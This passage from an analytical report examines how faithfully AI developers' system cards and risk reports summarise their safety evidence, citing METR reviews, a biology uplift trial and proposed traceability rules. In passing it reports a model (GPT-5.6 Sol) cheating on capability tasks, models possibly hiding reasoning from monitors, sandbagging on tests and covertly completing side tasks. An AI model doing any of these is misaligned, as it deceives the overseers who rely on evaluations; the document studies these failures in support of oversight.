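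In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers independently judged most of the tests, and all three settled disagreements together. The companies' safety teams had a chance to object. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so no more than 23 applied to any test.

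The scores were low even with partial credit. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for the protocol test but 8 of 22 for the long questions about biological threats. Combining the best practices from all three reports would have earned at least partial credit on 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report by adopting the others' practices.

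None of the reports met the remaining seven. They all lacked a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last of these gaps, so a systematic check supports the most important part of his criticism.

Some of the missing details change how the results look. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

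The virology result for o3 also changes with the test format. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its recommended format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but SecureBio had not yet published the recommended one, so readers of the system card could not have known how much the choice of format mattered.

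All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and the companies could not have followed the standard because their reports came out before it. STREAM also measures disclosure rather than accuracy, so a developer could meet every criterion and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a broader tool that collects published test results and shows how completely developers report them. It has the same limit by design, because whether a score is good enough for safety depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

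### What later system cards changed

Within months of Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now relied on filters to block harmful answers and on security to stop criminals from stealing the models. OpenAI made this change in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, even though the model performed about as well as o3 on the company's tests of dangerous capabilities. The change was consistent with OpenAI's prediction in the o3 card that its models would soon cross its biological risk threshold, but OpenAI did not base the new rating on test scores alone.

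A developer that treats its model as dangerous no longer has to explain why a high score is harmless, which removed one weakness from the summaries. The summaries have a new weakness because the developer must instead show that its safeguards work, and biology tests provide no evidence of that.

Outside testers have also started to publish their own results. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. The model outscored all the human experts on knowledge tests. Its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. Readers can therefore see when the test took place, which safeguards were active and how the model compared with humans. SecureBio also published the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* on a later OpenAI model.

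Some developers now correct their summaries in public. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) opens with a dated list of changes. Most are trivial, such as a test score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6%, but one fixes an overstated commitment. The card had described an earlier commitment as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models" to match its original promise. Readers could find this mistake because both the card and the original promise were public.

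### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Before METR placed staff inside Anthropic, it had already reviewed several of the company's reports with access to non-public material.

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), was a practice run. It considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act against their developer's wishes in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it along with a review by two of its own staff and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen redacted and unredacted drafts, and it agreed with the overall assessment.

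In February 2026, Anthropic also judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low, but its report covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions. It excluded cases where a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. Summarizing the verdict as "Opus 4.6 poses very low risk" omits this limit.

METR reviewed two unredacted versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March. It judged that the March version generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to resemble the March version in content, if not in wording, and promised another review if any differences materially affected its opinions. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the outside review influenced the text. METR published its reviews on 12 March, about a month after Anthropic published the report.

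The third document was a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR again wrote two reviews, one of the section as first submitted and one accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends that readers use the original review. That review is useful for judging how accurate Anthropic's summaries are without outside help, because it covers the version the company thought was good enough.

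METR also attached an appendix describing how it carried out each review and how the versions differed. Such disclosure is unusual. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had.

The main limit of these reviews is that METR worked from the reports and other material Anthropic chose to share, so it was less likely to find a test that Anthropic had never mentioned.

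### One model, several headline figures

A summary can also mislead when nobody disputes the data, because the author has to choose one figure from several defensible ones.

METR measures how capable a model is by its "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can run. METR gives the model over 100 software tasks that take people a few minutes to a day, and estimates the horizon from its successes and failures.

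In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate then depended on how to score the cheating:

- If METR counted it as failure, its usual rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours.
- If METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours.
- If METR counted it as success, the horizon was more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks.

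The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. According to R&D World, the confidence interval around the middle one ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that discarding the cheating meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

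An author could write only "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours" and link to METR's post, which contains that exact number. The reader would not learn that the model had cheated, arguably the most important finding for safety.

METR's post discloses at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it because METR had received sensitive information. The approved post still includes the account of the cheating, which suggests that OpenAI did not use the review to suppress bad news, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI removed other material.

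The other example concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower figure as the one for comparing models. But anyone who wants to know what Astra can do with a good harness needs the higher figure. So does anyone assessing misuse, because a determined attacker will not stick to the standard harness.

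Both examples measure capability, not safety. A model that can complete 270-hour tasks may be harmless even if one limited to much shorter tasks is not. Developers still use capability as a premise in safety arguments, so uncertainty about a model's capability can make its safety rating uncertain too.

### Tracing the "very low" rating of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's alignment risk rating for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, depends on a premise of this kind. Alignment risk is the risk that the model itself acts against people's wishes. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Opus 5, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, an earlier and more powerful Claude model.

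The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) supports the model's alignment risk rating partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The summary states that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. A reader who wants to check the rating therefore has to verify the Fable 5 assessment, the capability comparison, and the claim about alignment properties.

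If Anthropic's rating of Fable 5 was wrong, its rating of Opus 5 is probably wrong too. This risks the "layering" that the Senate committee criticised in the Iraq estimate, and the evidence for Opus 5's rating is in a different document about a different model. If Anthropic rates each new model by comparison with the last, readers will have to trace the evidence through more documents with every release.

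The word "overall" matters in the comparison of capabilities, because a model could be weaker on average and still be better at the few skills that sabotage requires, such as hiding its actions from a monitor. The comparison also depends on elicitation. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz objects to treating certain failed experiments as evidence of weakness. In one, Opus 5 sat idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study, which a sensible user would have noticed and fixed.

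The claim of "no new concerning alignment properties" depends on the reliability of the alignment tests behind it. Redwood Research argues that such assessments are less reliable than developers make them sound in system cards and risk reports. Models can probably recognise when they are being tested, testers may not draw out a model's full ability, and a model could deliberately underperform. These are reasons to doubt the tests, but they don't prove that the tests failed.

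Readers can trace the rating to the comparison, and the comparison to the published assessment of Fable 5 and the test results in the two system cards. But the transcripts and monitoring records Anthropic used to judge the models' behaviour are held inside the company, so outsiders cannot check whether a reviewer there overlooked a worrying transcript or explained it away.

Little outside evidence confirms this rating. METR's three reviews cover older models (Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6), so they support Anthropic's general method but not this rating, and METR's embedded team had not yet started work when Anthropic released Opus 5. New reviews might share the same weakness. Redwood Research notes that METR's own Frontier Risk Report also relies on alignment tests being reliable, though it states more uncertainty.

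A risk rating can stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic described the risk from Opus 4 as very low in 2025 and used the same words for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (June 2026) put that model's alignment risk at very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the increases, but a board member who remembers only the label would think that nothing had changed in a year.

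### Contradicted, unsupported or impossible to check

Critics of these documents often run together three different faults, which call for different remedies.

| Verdict | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts the statement | Meta treated its cyber tests as ruling out dangerous capabilities, but better elicitation raised one score from 5% to 100% | Correct the statement |
| The published evidence does not support the statement | OpenAI rated o3 below High without explaining how the four test results led to that rating | Publish the missing reasoning or weaken the claim |
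| Nobody outside can check the statement | Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but did not share the results | Publish the evidence or show it to an independent reviewer |

Contradictions are the rarest of the three, and even Meta's case is only a partial one. Stein-Perlman accepted Meta's conclusion that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, although Meta's argument for it was wrong. None of the checks described here showed that a developer's overall safety conclusion about a model was false.

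A low number of known errors is weak evidence that a developer's summaries are accurate, because outsiders can contradict a statement only if they have evidence. Developers that publish detailed results give critics more to check, so ranking developers by the number of errors found would favor those that publish little or nothing.

Most of the criticism from 2025 belongs in the second row. OpenAI could have fixed the o3 rating with a paragraph of explanation and no new tests. Critics exaggerate the second row's verdict more often than the others. An unsupported conclusion may well be true, and Stein-Perlman wrote that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims, not that the models were dangerous.

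Some statements in safety summaries look checkable but lack the details needed to check them. Anthropic tested how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. It set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg calculated that those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. No model could reach that if the scale stops at 100%. The scale may go higher, but Anthropic published neither its range nor the marking scheme, so readers cannot tell whether the threshold was meaningful.

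Anthropic gives reasons for the Opus 5 rating, and nothing public contradicts it. However, the public cannot check the last step of the reasoning, from transcripts to judgements about the model's behaviour.

Very few AI safety summaries have been checked against their evidence. Pitkin and colleagues compared 264 medical abstracts with their articles, whereas Reed and colleagues scored only three AI reports, on one type of test for one category of risk. Stein-Perlman discussed mostly the same three releases. METR has used confidential material to review three documents, all from Anthropic. Even if METR had found no serious faults in those three, and Anthropic's reports were typical, the share of reports with serious faults could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level.

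The summaries that outsiders have audited are probably among the best in the industry. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose developers that published a lot, and Anthropic volunteered for METR's first review. When Ho and Berg surveyed eight developers in 2025, they found no public information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk.

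## Traceability rules for AI safety summaries

Outsiders have checked few AI safety summaries, partly because each check is slow. The checker has to work out which test a sentence refers to, find the result and ask the developer for whatever is missing. Traceability rules would make the developer do much of this work in advance. Whether the summaries would become more accurate depends on five premises:

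- People make decisions on the basis of summaries.
- Summaries can drift from their evidence.
- Links make the drift detectable.
- Someone with access and independence will look.
- A developer that gets caught pays a cost.

### Testing the premises

Outsiders clearly rely on summaries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the results of one laboratory trial and saw each other's forecasts. A misleading account of the trial would presumably have changed their estimates too. Developers' own decisions depend less clearly on the published summary, since a system card usually comes out with the model, after executives have decided to release it.

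It is well established that summaries drift from the underlying evidence, and METR's reviews of Anthropic add a small example. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence about how far its models could automate research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

The other example is a similar survey in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR compared this with the system card, where Anthropic had disclosed that three of the 16 initially called this likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought that the report's sentence "somewhat overstates the results" and that the follow-up might have put pressure on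 the five.

The system card is public, so a reader with a link to the right page could have found this problem without METR's help. Links therefore help readers detect some drift, but not a finding that the author never mentioned, so this premise is only partly true.

Whether anyone checks the underlying evidence depends on the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not. Evaluators' access is improving. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects.

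Independence is harder to judge. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models. But when METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not do so, and METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

The weakest premise is that being caught has consequences. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6 was released about three months earlier. The visible consequences for Anthropic were some public criticism and a revision. METR could not hold back the release the way a journal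 editor can hold back a paper.

Even a small penalty can lead a developer to improve its wording if it cares about the reviewer's opinion. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. A developer that does not care has little reason to respond and probably will not invite a review.

### Seven candidate rules

Some of these rules are already in use or proposed. The others are inferences from the failures in nuclear power, defence, medicine and AI.

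| Rule | Wording | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact references | Every safety statement cites the document, version and page or test record that supports it | In use for climate and intelligence summaries; an inference for AI |
| Qualifiers beside the claim | Any limit that could change a reader's decision appears in the same sentence as the claim or the next one | An inference from the Columbia slide and from research on readers |
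| Unfavourable findings and open items | The summary lists the failed tests, contrary evidence and unresolved questions that bear on its conclusion | In use in British defence; *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes listing notable disagreements |
| Fixed versions | The summary names the exact model, safeguards and test setup, and dates every document it cites | Proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for models and safeguards; METR dates the reports it reviews |
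| Upward tracing | Before release, an independent reviewer takes the full list of tests and records how the summary treats each one | An inference from the gaps in existing reviews |
| Marked redactions | Each redaction appears in place, with its reason and a reviewer's view of its effect on the conclusion | In use in METR's reviews of Anthropic |
| Named signatory | A named person signs that the summary matches the evidence and lists what they read | Signatures are in use in defence; the list is an inference from the Nimrod case |

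Requiring exact references helps catch unsupported statements, sometimes before publication. During its 2025 pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious thoughts, the model may learn not to write them down, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An author who had to cite a record to support the word "negligible" would probably have found the problem while writing.

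A developer can evade this rule by citing a 200-page document without a page number, or by citing another summary. Adding references takes little work if authors do it as they write, but a lot if they do it afterwards, as the UK HPR1000 applicant discovered.

Requiring **qualifiers beside the claim** catches summaries that omit a claim's limits or widen its scope. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to mention the five changed answers next to "0 of 16". The easiest way to evade the rule is to add so many general warnings, such as "no test is perfect", that readers skip the specific one. The rule also makes sentences longer, so it should cover only limits that could change a decision.

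**Listing unfavourable findings and open items** addresses selective reporting and unfinished work presented as finished. It can be hard to decide which findings are unfavourable. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks when told to. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The correction was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more concerned that other experiments had undetected flaws. A list of open items should include such problems whichever way they change the result.

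A developer could evade the rule by dismissing a bad result as a faulty test before anyone draws up the list, or by hiding it among trivial items. The rule's main drawback is embarrassment, since journalists and competitors will read the list too.

**Fixed versions** let readers spot outdated evidence and see which criticisms still apply, and they take almost no effort to provide. A reader who mixed up METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report would blame Anthropic for faults it had already corrected. The rule fails if a developer substantially changes a model or its safeguards without changing the version name.

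**Marked redactions** show where the public version is incomplete. METR asks what a redaction covers, whether the stated reason is right, whether it fairly balances the company's interests against the public's, and whether it matters to any disagreement about the conclusion. The public report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, only other commercially sensitive information. METR also judged that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

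When details could help an attacker, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer show them to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. This review takes up the third party's time, and a developer can evade it by never putting the sensitive information in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a report that had no specific redactions to assess, though METR still used non-public evidence to review it.

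A **named signatory** has a personal reason to prevent overstatements, which addresses the weak premise about cost, but the signature does not itself catch any. QinetiQ's representatives signed off on the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, so the signatory should have to list what they read. A company could still choose a junior employee with no power to object, or let the signatory add "to the best of my knowledge". Real personal liability may also lead signatories to fill the summary with defensive legal caveats.

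**Upward tracing** is the only rule here that can reliably find a test the author left out, but it also takes the most work. Existing reviews fall well short of it. Anthropic gave METR information that was not in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether each piece belonged there. In the pilot, METR could interview only one employee and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into the models. Upward tracing fails if the developer leaves a test off the list it gives the reviewer.

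### What a published hash can prove

A cryptographic hash makes it harder to tamper with evidence that the public cannot see. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A developer could use a hash in three steps:

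1. The developer puts its test records in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the file private.
3. Later, it gives the file to a reviewer, who recalculates the hash and compares the two codes.

If the hashes match, the developer has not changed the file since it published the hash. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the sentence "The model failed 3 of 300 tests", an outsider could calculate the hash for every possible number of failures and see which one matched.

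When its models find security flaws in other people's software, Anthropic already publishes a hash first and promises the details once a fix is in place. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If the company withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay on the list, so it cannot quietly drop the finding.

The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or listed the hash. To be sure a file existed on a certain date, a reader needs a copy of the hash that someone outside the company saved at the time.

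A hash also cannot show that the evidence is good. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The other 367 were mistakes, and the hash of a mistaken finding is just as valid as the hash of a real one. A developer could likewise publish the hash of a badly designed safety test, or even of invented results, and the hashes would still match.

A single hash also does not prevent selective reporting, because a developer could commit to twenty sets of results and reveal only the best. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish a numbered hash for every planned test before running it and later account for each one, as with the numbered brake trials. This use of hashes is an inference from Anthropic's ledger, and it would not reveal tests that the developer ran but did not list.

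### One trial in three sentences

The trial that moved the forecasters' estimates is a good test of the rules, because both sides of the argument about AI and biology can misquote it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 had only the internet and 77 also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They attempted five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials.

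The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could give only an imprecise estimate of any effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks, a trial with these success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

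The researchers therefore added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

A reassuring summary such as "A randomised trial showed that AI does not help novices make viruses" treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect and extends a result about mid-2025 models to all AI.

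An author who wanted to alarm readers could write, "A randomised trial showed that AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to make a virus." The figure is real, but it applies to a typical task, not the whole sequence of tasks, and the sentence omits the uncertainty interval.

Both sentences could cite the same paper, and both links would work. A faithful sentence is longer:

"In a trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with mid-2025 AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the core laboratory tasks. This result is too uncertain to rule out that AI halved or doubled the success rate. A later analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62)."

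Its links would lead to these parts of the version dated 18 February 2026:

| Part of the sentence | Exact item |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 AI models | Section 4.4.2, list of models with dates |
| 5.2% and 6.6% | Section 2.2, main outcome for everyone in the trial |
| Halved or doubled | Section 2.2, interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio between the groups |
| 1.4 times, 0.74 to 2.62 | Section 2.3, estimate for a typical task |

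The exact references matter because the numbers are easy to confuse. Two different intervals end at 2.62, and the pooled analysis gave a separate estimate of 1.32 times for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. An author who attached "1.4 times" to the core sequence would be citing the wrong figure.

Hong and colleagues make this kind of checking fairly easy. They registered the main measure before the trial began, so readers can tell that the 1.4 estimate came from an analysis they added later. They also disclosed that they lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended but before they knew which participants had used AI.

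A reviewer tracing upward from the paper would find results that the faithful sentence omits. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models' safety filters were off, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. The researchers warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. A system card that cites the trial as evidence that a model is safe would need to include that warning.

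The developer would also have to list contrary evidence from other studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based biology tasks. The two results are compatible, since computer-based tasks do not test manual skill, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong impression.

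Even a careful summary can differ from its source. The trial team's plain-language account, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, puts the wide interval right beside the main result. However, it reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports 21 of 22. The conclusion is the same either way, and the team may have counted the steps differently, but a reader cannot check that without a link to the count.

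### The limits of spot checks

A reviewer with little time may check only a random sample of statements. Suppose a summary has 60 safety statements, six of them overstated, and the reviewer checks 15. The chance of missing all six is

(45 × 44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 16%

so the reviewer has about an 84% chance of finding at least one. That sounds good, but on average the sample will include only 1.5 of the six, and the others will stay in the summary unless the first discovery leads to a full check.

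If only one of the 60 statements is overstated, a reviewer who checks 15 at random has a 25% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to check 57. A single overstatement can do the most damage if the decision depends on it.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every overstatement. When two researchers examined the Eurocontrol safety case, each missed flaws that the other found. If the reviewer notices only half of the overstatements in the sample, the 84% falls to about 56% and the 25% to 12.5%.

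Random checks are still useful, because an author who doesn't know which statements will be checked has to be careful with all of them. The reviewer should also check every decisive statement, meaning any that would change a competent reader's decision if it were wrong. If ten of the 60 statements are decisive, checking those ten and a random five of the rest takes about as much effort as the original sample. The reviewer should decide which statements are decisive, since the author may not realise how much depends on a sentence.

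### Burden, speed and false reassurance

Most of the rules take little work to follow compared with producing the evidence. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers behind the biology trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. If finding and checking a reference takes half an hour, doing so for 60 statements takes 30 hours. Upward tracing takes much more work, and a small developer could reasonably limit it to the tests behind its decisive statements.

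Speed is a more serious problem. According to Righetti, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing training a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. A summary would then often cite evidence about an older model, which is acceptable if the author states which version the evidence covers.

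Righetti limits his proposal to releases the company can at least partly reverse. If a developer finds an error after launch, it can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. For a downloadable model, a reviewer should therefore check the decisive statements before release, even if that causes a delay. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, so readers can see whether the work was rushed.

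A developer could also follow the rules by giving every sentence a reference, qualifier and version number without anyone asking whether the argument makes sense. METR's most important criticisms of the February risk report were that the staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were poorly framed, and that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. None of these criticisms came from checking references. Reviewers therefore need to give their own opinion of the argument as well as check the references.

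The objection that these rules give false reassurance is the hardest to answer, because they do make a summary look more trustworthy. If Anthropic had corrected the miscounted survey answer before publication, every number might have matched its source, but the survey would still have been weak evidence about the risk. Readers who saw that the figures had passed an independent check might have trusted the conclusion more than the evidence justified.

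Reviewers can partly remedy this by stating exactly what they checked, for example: "I compared all ten decisive statements and five others with the test records, but I did not repeat any tests or look for tests missing from the list." *Audit Cards* recommends that evaluators also disclose their background, conflicts of interest and level of access. This information should appear beside the conclusion, because it helps only the people who read it.
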